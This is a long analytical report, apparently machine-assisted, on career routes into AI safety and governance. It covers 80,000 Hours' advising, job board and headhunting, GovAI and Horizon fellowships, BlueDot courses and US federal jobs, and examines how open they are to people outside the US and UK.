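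The ratio is only a rough acceptance rate. One person can apply twice, or apply in December and have the call in January. Some people whom 80,000 Hours accepts never book, and others have a second call. Advisers have also begun approaching promising people themselves, so some calls may not start with an ordinary application. Some of these errors raise the ratio and others lower it, and the published totals don't show which are larger.

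The pool of applicants also changed. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, then found that the adverts weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. If many of the extra applicants were a poor fit, a strong applicant's chances fell by less than the table suggests.

### How the job board chooses and ranks vacancies

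The job board published 5,498 vacancies in 2024. Staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and get suggestions from experts, colleagues and the public. 80,000 Hours includes a job if it could help solve one of its priority problems or give someone career capital for working on them later. When staff already know the employer and the type of job, they normally spend less than a minute on a listing. They take longer over unfamiliar ones and sometimes ask an outside expert.

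80,000 Hours endorses the jobs on its board but not the employers, so it can advertise a safety job at an AI company without approving of everything the company does. Users still have to judge the employer for themselves. 80,000 Hours says it wouldn't recommend a job that directly causes a lot of harm, even for a greater good, and warns that working for a harmful organisation can change a person's values.

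Users can sort the vacancies by publication date, by deadline, or by either of two scores that combine a listing's age with the staff's rating of it. Both scores equal 1,000 × (rating + 1) ÷ dᵏ, where d is the number of working days since publication. The exponent k is 1.8 for "Recent Ranked" and 1.1 for "Ranked", so each time a listing's age doubles, its score falls by about 71 per cent in "Recent Ranked" and 53 per cent in "Ranked". "Ranked" therefore suits someone who looks at the board once a month better, because a very good job from three weeks ago may be far down the list in "Recent Ranked".

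After the change of strategy, 80,000 Hours began highlighting jobs that it thought would help AGI go well. In late 2025 it tested other ranking algorithms for its job board and found that the existing one performed best. Automation and a better design more than halved the main staff time the board needed over two years, while clicks through to vacancies doubled.

### From a hiring manager's request to a list of names

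80,000 Hours first ran a headhunting service from 2018 to January 2021. It stopped because it had too many programmes for its size and early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. By 2023, it knew more candidates and there were more jobs in AI safety and policy. It also expected powerful AI sooner, so it valued services that worked quickly. It restarted headhunting that year.

A headhunting search begins when an employer describes a vacancy. 80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist* (2026), a job advert, describes the usual steps. The headhunter talks to the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes, or reads their comments on a first list, and then uses the AI model Claude to write criteria for judging candidates. Software applies these criteria to a database of more than 16,000 people. The headhunter looks through the top 100 to 300, removes most of them, adds anyone else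 who seems suitable and sends the list to the employer, who decides whom to contact. As of 2025, 80,000 Hours did not pitch jobs to candidates or help assess them.

Automation at first made this much quicker. 80,000 Hours launched a version in April 2025 in which the hiring manager filled in a form, a language model produced the list and a person checked it. The human work fell from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes. The team delivered 100 searches in the second quarter of that year, beating its previous record of 47, but it didn't know how the automated lists compared with the old ones.

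By the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours was focusing on searches that combined AI with human judgement. It had decided that a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones. The 2026 advert again lists a search as taking two to five hours, so automation now mostly lets a headhunter consider more people in the same time. The headhunting service also grew. In one quarter of 2026 it ran 187 searches for 79 organisations, and hiring managers contacted suggested candidates more than 2,000 times, or about 11 per search.

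The database still misses many of the people employers hire. De Santis (2026), in an August recruitment post for 80,000 Hours, wrote that roughly half of the people eventually hired for jobs the organisation ran searches for had never been in the database. 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead* (2026), an advert for one of the roles in that recruitment round, puts the share at closer to two-thirds for the most important searches. It also estimates a one in six chance that the person hired was on the list 80,000 Hours sent.

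A second problem is that, if half of the people hired are in the database and a sixth are on the list, 80,000 Hours suggests at most about a third of the eventual hires already in its database. It acknowledges that it can overlook people because it knows too little about their experience and interests. One in six is still a high share for a single source of candidates, and few organisations would publish such unflattering results.

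### Evidence that the services work

Nearly all the evidence comes from 80,000 Hours itself. People who had calls in 2024 rated their usefulness at 6.03 out of 7 on average. On its advising page, 80,000 Hours reports that 95 per cent of advisees would recommend the service and 76 per cent changed their plans to something with more impact. The page doesn't give the number of respondents, and those who found the call helpful may have been more willing to reply. Advisees also judge for themselves what counts as "higher impact", perhaps by standards they learned from the adviser.

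In a 2022 user survey, half of the 2,138 respondents said 80,000 Hours had increased the impact of their careers. Only 266 respondents, about 12 per cent, thought there was more than a 30 per cent chance that it had caused them to take a new job or graduate course. Twenty-six said it had reduced their impact, mainly because it demoralised them or led them to work that didn't suit them.

The survey can't show how common these outcomes are among all users. 80,000 Hours advertised it in its newsletter, on its podcast and on social media, and emailed former advisees, some rejected applicants, and people it had already recorded as successes. The fall from 50 to 12 per cent is still informative, because it shows how many fewer of the same respondents made the claim when they had to name a job or course.

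More than 3,000 people have told 80,000 Hours that they significantly changed their career plans because of it, according to its *Work with us*. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have changed direction anyway. 80,000 Hours could estimate this better by tracking applicants who only just got an advising call and those who only just missed one, since the two groups should be very similar.

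#### Placements from the job board

80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found an opportunity through the job board in 2024, and by September 2025 it knew of another 40 for that year. These opportunities include grants and volunteer projects as well as jobs. It thinks the true total could be up to three times as high, because people report late or not at all. Even if tripled, the 2024 figure would be fewer than eight placements per hundred vacancies published.

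80,000 Hours later surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and learned of around 181 new placements. At the 45 that gave usable answers, people who came through the board made up about 21 per cent of the top candidates. The median organisation rated the board 8 out of 10 as a source of applications, although the number of weaker candidates from the board had grown since 2024.

If the figure is right, the board is an important source of good applicants for those 45 employers. The figure may not hold for the other 46, and top candidates don't always get the job. Employers also can't tell whether an applicant would have found the vacancy without the board, which lists only jobs that are already public. People who follow the Centre for the Governance of AI closely would probably have seen its vacancies anyway, but a newcomer to the field might never have heard of it.

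#### Placements from headhunting

80,000 Hours uses a stricter test for its headhunting figures. By September 2025 it had run 491 searches since restarting the service, and it knew of 24 placements that the searches had helped bring about. It identified 15 cases from 2025 in which it thought the job would probably have gone unfilled. In each, the employer hired someone who wasn't already under consideration and hadn't applied by another route.

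That is better evidence than a satisfaction score, because the employer can check whether it already knew about the person. But it only shows that the employer would have missed this candidate, and the employer might then have hired its second choice. By August 2026 the service had "helped place" more than 40 people since the start of 2025. The announcement doesn't include the number who met the stricter test.

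How much a placement adds depends on how good the employer's next-best candidate was. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, a job-seeker described applying for about 25 jobs linked to effective altruism in 2025. Every one attracted hundreds of candidates, and one had more than 1,200. Yet the headhunters get more requests than they can handle. Both accounts can be true if few of the applicants have the right experience. Organisations working on AI risk often tell 80,000 Hours that experienced people are the hardest to hire, particularly in policy, law, operations and management. If so, placing a senior lawyer is likely to make more difference than placing a recent graduate, which may explain why the advisers now prefer people with five years of work experience.

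### Who the services reach

80,000 Hours has published no recent breakdown by country of its users, its advisees or the jobs it lists. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 gives the number of applications, calls, clicks and placements, but not where the people were. The summary of the 2022 user survey covers gender, age, education and ethnicity, and 72 per cent of respondents were white. Ethnicity is a poor guide to where someone lives, since a respondent of Indian descent could live in Delhi or London.

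The only available breakdown of applicants by location is nearly 13 years old. 80,000 Hours' *Coaching Applications Analysis* used internet addresses to locate the 91 people who applied for advice between October 2013 and January 2014. Thirty-four were in the United States, 28 in Britain, and five each in Canada and Australia, together 79 per cent of the total. Four were in East Asia, two in Africa and two in the Middle East, and the list has no entry for Latin America or South Asia. The analysis covers three months when 80,000 Hours was tiny, so it can't describe the people who apply now.

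Newer figures on applications and calls by country would help both 80,000 Hours and its critics. If few people in Brazil apply, it may need to advertise there or translate more of its work. If many apply but few get calls, it should review its criteria or the software that applies them.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that its job board may under-represent jobs outside the US and UK, and that it is less able to find and assess vacancies in languages other than English. A post at a Brazilian regulator, advertised in Portuguese, could suit Luísa better than anything on the board and never appear there. 80,000 Hours tells users not to take a job's absence as a bad sign, but they still have to find unlisted jobs some other way.

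The board includes a fair number of remote jobs open to people around the world. 80,000 Hours offers filters for salary, highlighted jobs and career development on its front page, but its published search instructions don't list a filter for employers that sponsor visas. Luísa could search the listings for an exact phrase, such as "remote" or "visa sponsorship". She might miss some suitable jobs, because 80,000 Hours uses AI to shorten the job descriptions and a summary could leave out the visa policy.

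#### Working hours and language

80,000 Hours prefers new advisers to live in London, with Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area as the other main options. It will consider other places if the adviser's day overlaps significantly with UK and US working hours. It wants anyone running its candidate database remotely to share working hours with both Pacific and Central European time.

This is easier in some places than others. In the northern winter, someone working nine to five in Recife shares five working hours with London and six with Washington. Someone in Delhi shares two and a half with London and none with Washington, and someone in Beijing shares none with either. An advisee in Beijing can take one evening call, but an adviser there would have to take evening calls every week. The requirement is reasonable for a small team that needs to talk to employers in London and Washington,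 but it makes hiring advisers who know Asian employers first-hand harder.

The advising page is in English and doesn't offer calls in any other language, although one adviser hosts a podcast in Spanish. Volunteers have translated some articles into Spanish, Portuguese, French, German, Norwegian, Italian, Polish and Korean. 80,000 Hours' *Translations of our content* warns that some of these may be out of date, and lists none in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Indonesian. Luísa could read material from the career guide and an article on preventing an AI catastrophe in Portuguese, but she would still need English for the application and the call.

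Local groups might fill some of these gaps, but the *Exploratory Careers Landscape Survey 2020* found that organisers outside the US and UK were especially likely to say that the available career advice was inadequate for their members and that local advice needed to improve. Organisers still widely considered 80,000 Hours' general advice useful, but general advice can't explain local details such as how a law graduate gets into a Brazilian ministry.

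Luísa can also add her details to 80,000 Hours' user portal, which now collects the information it shares with employers. In its 2026 advert for someone to run the database, 80,000 Hours says the person might set up data-sharing arrangements with fellowships and training programmes. If those arrangements are made, employers she had never thought of approaching could hear about her because she had a place on one of those programmes.

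## GovAI's fellowships and BlueDot Impact's online courses

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and BlueDot Impact run two of the best-known training programmes in AI governance. GovAI pays small groups to spend three months doing research in its offices. BlueDot teaches free courses by video call and has more than 10,000 alumni across all of them. Someone working in Recife, Brazil, could take BlueDot's governance course without leaving the city. A GovAI fellowship would mean giving up their job and moving to London, but it would bring them much closer to a career in the field.

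### Three months in London or Washington

GovAI started at Yale in 2016 and is now an independent think tank. It moved its British office from Oxford to central London in April 2025, and its first fellowship in Washington began that October.

Every fellow has a supervisor from GovAI's staff or its wider network. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then choose a research project with the supervisor's help. They might write a journal article, a report or an op-ed. GovAI also runs weekly seminars, question sessions with experts, and meetings where fellows comment on each other's unfinished work. It provides a desk and weekday lunches, and the lunches may help newcomers who know nobody in AI governance meet people who work in it.

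In 2026 GovAI added an Applied Track in London for people who want non-research roles, because the field was short of staff in areas such as operations, communications and programme management. Partner organisations propose some of the projects, so a fellow may spend three months on work that a possible employer or funder asked for. According to GovAI, these partners have included the UK's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving.

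GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* and GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* give the terms for the fellowships that begin in January 2027.

| | London | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 12 weeks | £12,000, plus help with travel | $21,000, plus help with travel |
| Permission to work | GovAI can sponsor a three-month visa | Applicants must already have the right to work in the US |
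| Attendance | In person and full time | In person and normally full time |
| Exceptions | Sometimes, for exceptional senior candidates | Part-time places for some people already doing relevant work in Washington |

The Washington fellowship doesn't require US citizenship. A Brazilian with a green card could do it, but Luísa doesn't have one, so London is her only option.

The London pay comes to £1,000 a week, which makes the fellowship possible for someone without family money. GovAI makes its decisions in October for a January start, and warns that people who need a visa must spend part of the wait in the country where they apply. A three-month visa also leaves little time to look for work after the fellowship ends.

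### 81 places and 18,000 applications

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of fellows in 2025 as 81, but the director's opening note says 74. The report doesn't explain the difference. Applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, so there was about one place for every 222 applications on the higher count of fellows, or every 243 on the lower.

Those odds may be slightly better than the year before. GovAI describes 81 fellows as a 125 per cent increase, which implies it had 36 in 2024, or 0.37 per cent of that year's applications. Places grew a little faster than applications because GovAI went from two cohorts a year to three. Over a longer period, the odds have become far worse. In about 2023, when GovAI was first trying out its Policy Program, a staff member estimated in a comment under *AI strategy career pipeline* that the summer fellowship accepted around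 5 per cent of applicants. GovAI was already rejecting people who seemed very promising.

As with 80,000 Hours' advising calls, this ratio is only a rough acceptance rate, partly because fellows who started in January 2025 had applied the year before. It is also a poor guide to a particular applicant's chances, because GovAI doesn't publish how many people pass each stage of selection. If most of the 18,000 had no relevant background, a good candidate's odds could be many times better.

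Selection starts with a written application. People who do well take an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes, and those who pass do a paid work test. The last stage is an interview and reference checks. GovAI looks for clear writing and good reasoning, useful expertise, judgement about which research is worth doing, and openness to feedback. It has no strict degree requirement but expects the most promising London candidates to have some relevant graduate study, research or professional experience.

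Luísa could do every stage from Recife, and GovAI would pay her for the longest exercise. Distance becomes a problem only after she gets an offer. Her weak point is experience, since a law degree and a job at a law firm don't show that she can write about AI policy. A short published analysis of a Brazilian AI bill would help, and she could write one before the next round. Applications for summer 2027 closed on 22 November 2026.

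GovAI accepts applications from anywhere in the world, but it doesn't publish its fellows' nationalities or where they lived when they applied. Alumni of African training programmes have gone on to GovAI, so applicants from outside Western countries can succeed. But a few known cases can't show whether an applicant from Lagos or Recife does as well as an equally good one from London, or how many people turn down a place because they can't afford to leave home.

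### What fellows do afterwards

About 60 per cent of GovAI's alumni are in a longer-term AI governance job a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. Recent fellows have gone to the UK AI Security Institute, to think tanks such as the Institute for Law and AI, and to companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

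That is a high share for a three-month programme, but it doesn't show how many fellows entered the field because of the fellowship. GovAI picks people who already reason well, write well and want to work in the field, and some have years of experience. Many would have found a job in it anyway. If 60 of every 100 fellows go on to work in the field, the fellowship added ten people if 50 would have done so without it, and 40 if only 20 would have.

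The figure also describes earlier and smaller cohorts, because when GovAI wrote the report at the start of 2026, nobody from the 2025 cohorts had been out of the programme for a full year. The larger, more recent cohorts may do less well if the number of jobs doesn't keep up. GovAI has since built its first full database of alumni careers. As with the advising calls, it could learn more by also following people who narrowly missed a place.

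*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an outside count covering more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, 118 of them from GovAI, similarly finds that roughly 80 per cent were still working in AI safety. Its author calls the figure a rough indication because it relied on quick judgements about which jobs counted. The dataset also includes only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of the total, and people who left the field have less reason to list it. The author says the data can't yet show the fellowships' counterfactual effect.

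Of the 118 GovAI alumni, 24 had also done another fellowship, 12 of them after GovAI, so for those 12 GovAI wasn't the last step before a permanent job. Moving from one short contract to another is easier for people who can live cheaply between contracts and don't need a new visa each time.

GovAI also offers a longer option, a one-year post as a Research Scholar. It had 15 scholars in 2025 and hoped to support 18 to 20 in 2026. Some scholars work temporarily inside the British government or the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Scholars from 2025 moved on to the AI Security Institute, Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

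### A remote programme for people near Washington

GovAI's Policy Program is part-time and doesn't require participants to move, so it seems the obvious choice for people outside the hubs. It launched as an eight-week programme for graduate students and professionals. The 2025 version was fully remote and ran for twelve weeks, with guided reading, workshops and seminars. Sixteen people completed it, and 90 per cent of survey respondents said they would strongly recommend it.

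In 2026 GovAI planned a closed round in the spring and an open one in the autumn. It limited the autumn round, now named the U.S. AI Policy Program, to US government staff and researchers at think tanks, and gave preference to people living around Washington. Participants spent five hours a week on it and could attend the evening sessions by video or at the Washington office. To list the programme on a CV, they had to attend nine of the twelve sessions, write a memo or op-ed, and pass an oral exam.

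The restriction makes sense if the aim is to teach people who will soon advise members of Congress. But the one GovAI programme Luísa could have taken from home, without paying for travel, no longer admits people like her.

GovAI also favoured Washington in its other plans. It expected about 100 fellows in 2026, up nearly 25 per cent, with a larger Washington cohort in the summer. It now plans two Washington fellowships a year, with about 20 people in each. People without the right to work in the US can't apply for these roughly 40 places. The London intake is growing too, so they haven't lost places, but they are eligible for only part of the increase.

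Expansion is slow because each fellow needs pay, a desk and a supervisor. A research manager in Washington looks after around ten people. GovAI spent $11.9 million in total in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. About 60 per cent of the 2025 spending went on staff costs, including fellows' pay.

### BlueDot's governance course

BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as a set of reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Adding a student to its courses costs far less than adding a fellow at GovAI. By BlueDot's count, it taught 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and the total has now passed 10,000. These figures cover all its courses, including technical AI safety and biosecurity, and BlueDot doesn't give a separate number for governance. *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* (Open Philanthropy, 2024) records a grant of £3,867,018 over two years. Open Philanthropy also funds GovAI.

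The governance course takes about 40 hours. Each of its six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises, followed by a two-hour small-group discussion led by a Teaching Fellow who works in AI governance. Students take the course over six days or six weeks, and BlueDot tries to match them with a group that fits their schedule.

BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* describes a course on advanced AI and the public decisions that shape it. The course doesn't cover company compliance or include a research placement. It relies heavily on American examples, with some material on Britain, the EU, China and international agreements. The American material is useful for following the debate, since most of the leading AI companies are in the US, but a student in Brazil would have to work out for herself what applies there.

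#### Getting in

In 2024 BlueDot reviewed a round of applications to its governance course and found that four mistakes accounted for 92 per cent of rejections. Thirty-seven per cent of rejected applicants were too vague about how they would use the course to do good, and 32 per cent had misunderstood what it was for. Another 17 per cent had overly complicated career plans, and 6 per cent gave contradictory goals.

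BlueDot illustrated the second mistake with two invented lawyers. One worked for a bank and wanted help complying with the EU's AI Act, which made them a poor fit. The other worked for Ireland's data protection regulator and would soon be responsible for its AI policy, which made them a good fit. Luísa's job at a law firm puts her closer to the first. She would need to explain how she planned to move into public work, with concrete next steps.

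People who already know the field can name those steps more easily. BlueDot's model applicants mention jobs at GovAI and Epoch AI, or fellowships such as Horizon, which places people in the US government. An applicant from a country with no such employers has to describe a route that few people have taken, and may sound vague even after thinking it through carefully. BlueDot's published advice reduces this disadvantage for applicants who find it.

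Many people also hear about the courses from someone already in the network. Jones (2024) reviewed a round of BlueDot's technical course in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. About 60 per cent of the people accepted had come through a recommendation. Around 20 per cent came from the effective altruism community and 15 per cent from 80,000 Hours. BlueDot accepted 58 per cent of applicants who had heard of the course through 80,000 Hours and 14 per cent of those who came from LinkedIn adverts, though it didn't normally consider how applicants had found the course when it judged them. Jones thought people from 80,000 Hours already shared BlueDot's way of thinking about AI safety and had a clearer idea of how they could contribute.

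### Who gets from the course to a job

BlueDot doesn't publish a full list of its participants' countries. The best evidence is a comparison in Jones's review between "strong" participants and the rest. Participants counted as strong if they had an outstanding application, completed a high-quality project or impressed the person leading their group. Among participants whose country BlueDot knew, people from countries with an average GDP per person of $20,000 or less made up 6 per cent of the strong group and 19 per cent of the rest.

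Jones suggested several explanations. People in richer countries may have had more practice in the kind of writing and reasoning the projects required, or more money and free time to spend on them. They also had better internet connections and equipment. BlueDot already offered small grants for project costs and better audio, but the project grants didn't pay people for their time. Jones decided to keep country out of the selection process, partly because using it would be unfair and could increase inequality.

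The comparison covers only one round of a technical course in 2024, and a governance course may attract different people. The definition of "strong" also favours clear writing, presumably in English, and Jones acknowledged that it missed people who went on to do valuable work. Even so, the comparison suggests that admission does not ensure equal access, since the gap appeared among people already admitted to a free online course.

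Many participants also do not finish the course. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that half of the participants in the next round of the technical course completed a project, up from 36 per cent, and 67 per cent attended the eighth session. Neither figure is broken down by participants' location.

BlueDot now says 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". It doesn't define an impactful role or say where the graduates live. If the rate applied to all 10,000 alumni, about 2,500 people would have found such roles, yet BlueDot also says only a few thousand people worldwide are working to make AI go well. Both statements could be true if the 25 per cent refers only to recent graduates, or includes people who already worked in the field and changed jobs. The figure isn't comparable with GovAI's 60 per cent, which counts longer-term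 jobs in AI governance a year later.

BlueDot's governance page names 25 employers of its alumni, including Anthropic, RAND, the European Commission, the United Nations and GovAI, all with headquarters in Western countries. This list doesn't settle the matter either, because BlueDot probably chose names that readers would recognise, and an employer such as a ministry in Nairobi might be missing for that reason alone. Some alumni also had these jobs before they took the course. One of BlueDot's model applicants in 2024 already worked on AI policy at a think tank.

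There is good evidence that online courses widen access to learning, but whether they widen access to jobs is mostly untested. To test this, BlueDot would need to publish how many people from each country it accepted, how many finished, and how many had a new job in the field a year later. It would also help to know how many moved abroad for those jobs, since a Kenyan who finishes the course and gets a job in London shows that people can get from Nairobi to a hub, but not that there is work in Nairobi.

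#### More graduates for the same places

Better courses don't increase the number of fellowships. In 2024 BlueDot trained 3,500 people, while GovAI had about 36 fellows. If a tenth of those students had wanted a GovAI fellowship, there would have been nearly ten of them for each place, in addition to the thousands of applicants who had never taken a BlueDot course. Training more people gives GovAI a better group to choose from, which may be good for the field, but it also makes each graduate's certificate less distinctive.

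BlueDot has tried to address this with its *Career Transition Grants*, which provide $20,000 to $200,000 for people leaving a job to enter the field. Applicants don't need to have taken a course, but they must show evidence that they can carry out their plan and that it could plausibly reduce a catastrophic risk. For Luísa, even the smallest grant would pay for several months of full-time research in Recife, without needing a visa or paying London rent, though she would still have to find her own supervisor.

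Where an applicant lives also matters at BlueDot, which can't send money to 23 countries and territories. Most are under sanctions or at war, but the list also includes India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's people. A student in Delhi can take the same course as Luísa but, while living there, can't receive the grants meant to help with the next step.

BlueDot also offers in-person programmes for people who want to enter the field quickly. In 2026 it moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco, which put its staff nearer to the AI companies. The move does not affect its online discussion groups, but it suggests that BlueDot sees an advantage in being close to employers, even though it was built on remote teaching.

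Outside the hubs, the course is probably most useful to people who already have a relevant job. An official at a Brazilian regulator could spend six weeks learning how other governments test and regulate advanced AI, and use that knowledge at work the following month. The official wouldn't need a fellowship, a visa or a new employer, or have to compete with 18,000 other people. This strengthens the case for Luísa to look for a public job in Brasília while she takes the course.

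## Jobs in the US government and the citizenship rule

80,000 Hours expects the US federal government to be the world's most consequential regulator of AI, and thinks working for it may be the best way for a well-suited person to do good. Most federal jobs require US citizenship, so most people in the world can't follow this advice. Americans who follow it usually have to move to Washington, and for many of the jobs they also have to choose a political party.

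### The case for federal work

The US government has jurisdiction over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and over key parts of the supply chain for AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can stop American companies from selling advanced chips to a particular country or buyer. Politicians rarely have time to learn these subjects and often defer to their staff, so 80,000 Hours thinks even fairly junior officials can make a big difference.

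80,000 Hours also thinks that carrying out a policy well is often harder than coming up with one, citing the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 with broad public support. They dealt mainly with prescriptions, and deaths kept rising through 2022 as illegally produced fentanyl spread. In a recent poll, 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but 80,000 Hours worries that the most obvious rules today won't fit the risks a few years from now. The opioid laws show how easily a popular policy can fail to solve the problem it was meant to address. They are weaker evidence that a few more capable officials would have helped, since nobody knows what those officials would have changed.

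*Working in US AI policy* (80,000 Hours, 2019, revised 2023) tries to quantify one official's influence. It divides the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year among about 12,000 political appointees and senior civil servants, and gets $142 million each, although the $1.2 trillion budget it quotes would give $100 million. 80,000 Hours treats the result as an upper bound, because a manager and the manager's staff can't all control the same money. In its simple model, an official in Washington would spend about 6 per cent of a career at that level, or less than two and a half years out of forty.

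80,000 Hours' conversations with officials may be more informative. Most of the mid-level and senior officials it spoke to could describe a time when they had a large positive effect, usually by stopping a policy that would have done unintended harm. 80,000 Hours couldn't check these stories, and people tend to remember their successes.

Officials can also do harm, and 80,000 Hours considers the risk higher in government than in most other governance careers. A bad law is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report. Officials might also give the impression that someone is managing the risks of AI when nobody is, or tie AI safety so closely to one political camp that the other dismisses it.

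### Parties, credentials and a route that closed

Jobs in Congress are almost always partisan. The president's team also chooses roughly 4,000 political appointees, who hold the most senior posts in the executive branch and usually leave when the administration does. Past donations to one party can rule someone out of jobs with the other. 80,000 Hours' guide *The US AI policy landscape* adds that registering with a party, or joining its student group, can have a similar but milder effect. Career civil servants keep their jobs when a new president takes office, but they have to carry out the new administration's policies even if they disagree with them.

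Congress is the quickest route into government for a young American. Many offices ask only for a bachelor's degree, and a strong intern can reach an influential policy job in two or three years. The starting pay is poor, and weeks of more than 60 hours are common when Congress is in session. Federal agencies can take months to answer an application. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion is slow, and against doing a doctorate, which can take more than six years.

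State governments are an option for Americans who don't want to move to Washington. The jobs are less competitive, and states can act sooner than Congress. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks, and New York enacted similar rules in January 2026. Congress could override such laws, though, which would waste some of the work that went into them.

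On its current page, 80,000 Hours still suggests the Presidential Management Fellowship as a way into White House offices, but the programme no longer exists. It trained people with advanced degrees for federal leadership. President Trump ended it on 19 February 2025, according to *Congressional Letter*, in which more than 500 fellows and alumni ask Congress to restore it. The programme had accepted 11.5 per cent of applicants in 2024, and 87 per cent of its fellows had moved into permanent government jobs. Foreigners lost much less than Americans did, because although they could apply, the government warned on the PMF Program's *Citizenship* page that openings for them were "very limited, if any".

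### What remains open to foreigners

Outside government, non-citizens can work for many think tanks and advocacy groups, and for some organisations that do research under government contracts. Congressional offices that accept green card holders may still prefer citizens. Executive branch offices are more reluctant, partly because many of their jobs need a security clearance.

People who live abroad may still be unable to get a job that is open to non-citizens. Harvard Law School tells its foreign students that American employers have to make sure everyone they hire has legal permission to work in the country. Luísa would need an employer to sponsor her visa, and a think tank can avoid the fees, paperwork and delay by hiring another good candidate who doesn't need sponsorship.

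People who do make the move often start with a degree at an American university, then get a temporary work visa, a green card and finally citizenship. This can take more than a decade, and some never get past the visa. If Luísa began a master's degree in 2027 and everything took ten years, she couldn't apply for most federal jobs until 2037. She could do useful work at a think tank in the meantime, but people in Washington often move between think tanks and government, and most of the government jobs would be closed to her.

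### The Horizon Fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, helps people with technical knowledge get past some of these obstacles. It trains fellows in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, helps them find a place in government or a think tank, and pays them while they work there. Applicants don't need policy experience. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists Horizon's terms for 2027.

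| | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical experience | Under 3 years, no doctorate | 3 years or more, or a doctorate | 12 years or more, including leadership |
| Base salary | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more |
| First term | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Possible hosts | Think tanks | Federal agencies, Congress, think tanks | Federal agencies, Congress, think tanks |

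Fellows also get $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. Some can renew for a second term. Junior congressional staff earn little, so the funding removes one of the main reasons to work elsewhere.

Applicants answer written questions, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Those who succeed train remotely and part time from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. In April and May they approach possible hosts, and Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. Nearly all find a place, and most get more than one offer. The host decides what the fellow works on.

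The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026, according to its job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Horizon says that over 90 per cent of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government. That is higher than GovAI's 60 per cent, but Horizon counts any policy job, and its fellows have already spent months working inside the institutions that might hire them.

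According to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, Horizon opened its 2024 round to US citizens, green card holders and foreign students on Optional Practical Training, which lets them work for a limited time after an American degree. These terms would have excluded Luísa, but a foreign student finishing a degree in Boston could apply, mainly for a think tank placement.

A newer programme, Horizon's Career Accelerator, runs online from September to May, so in principle someone could take it from anywhere. Horizon can't sponsor visas for participants and generally expects them to have permission to work in the US already, although it will consider exceptional applicants from abroad (La Follette School, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, 2026). Horizon did offer to sponsor a visa for the staff job it advertised, so on paper Luísa had a better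 chance of working for Horizon than of becoming one of its fellows.

### The dispute over who pays the fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report in Fortune, described the funder as having ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The criticism was that donors with strong views about AI were paying people who helped shape the rules for it.

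Horizon's defence begins with the government's shortage of people who understand AI, which few people deny. In a profile that November, the Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023) described AI as moving faster than lawmakers could understand it, and Horizon as an attempt to supply public servants who did. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, doesn't select fellows for their ideology and lets the host direct their work.

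The dispute resumed in late 2025 with the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It identified two fellows who had worked on export controls, one at a House committee and the other at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Many effective altruists support such controls. The article also reported that Republican Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks's office didn't reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

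None of this shows that a fellow changed a policy. A senator who already wanted to restrict chip sales to China would have good reason to ask for a fellow who knew about chips. The newspaper's source close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism, and others had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. "Covertly" seems too strong, since the newspaper found the details about the two fellows in profiles Horizon had published.

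Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected on different grounds. Stretton considers it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funders, whether or not anyone can prove influence. Horizon's reply that the hosts direct the work is a good answer to the suspicion that donors instruct fellows, but it is less convincing about who becomes a fellow. 80,000 Hours recommends this route to people worried about catastrophic risk, so such people are probably more common among the applicants than among congressional staff in general, even if Horizon never asks what anyone believes.

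Horizon's funding is more varied than the criticism suggests, but some of it is hard to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers, based on tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's giving, supplied $11.8 million, or about 39 per cent. Another $14 million came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for individual donors. The filings don't identify those donors, so outsiders can't tell how many have ties to effective altruism. Horizon could answer part of Stretton's objection by naming the donors, if they agreed.

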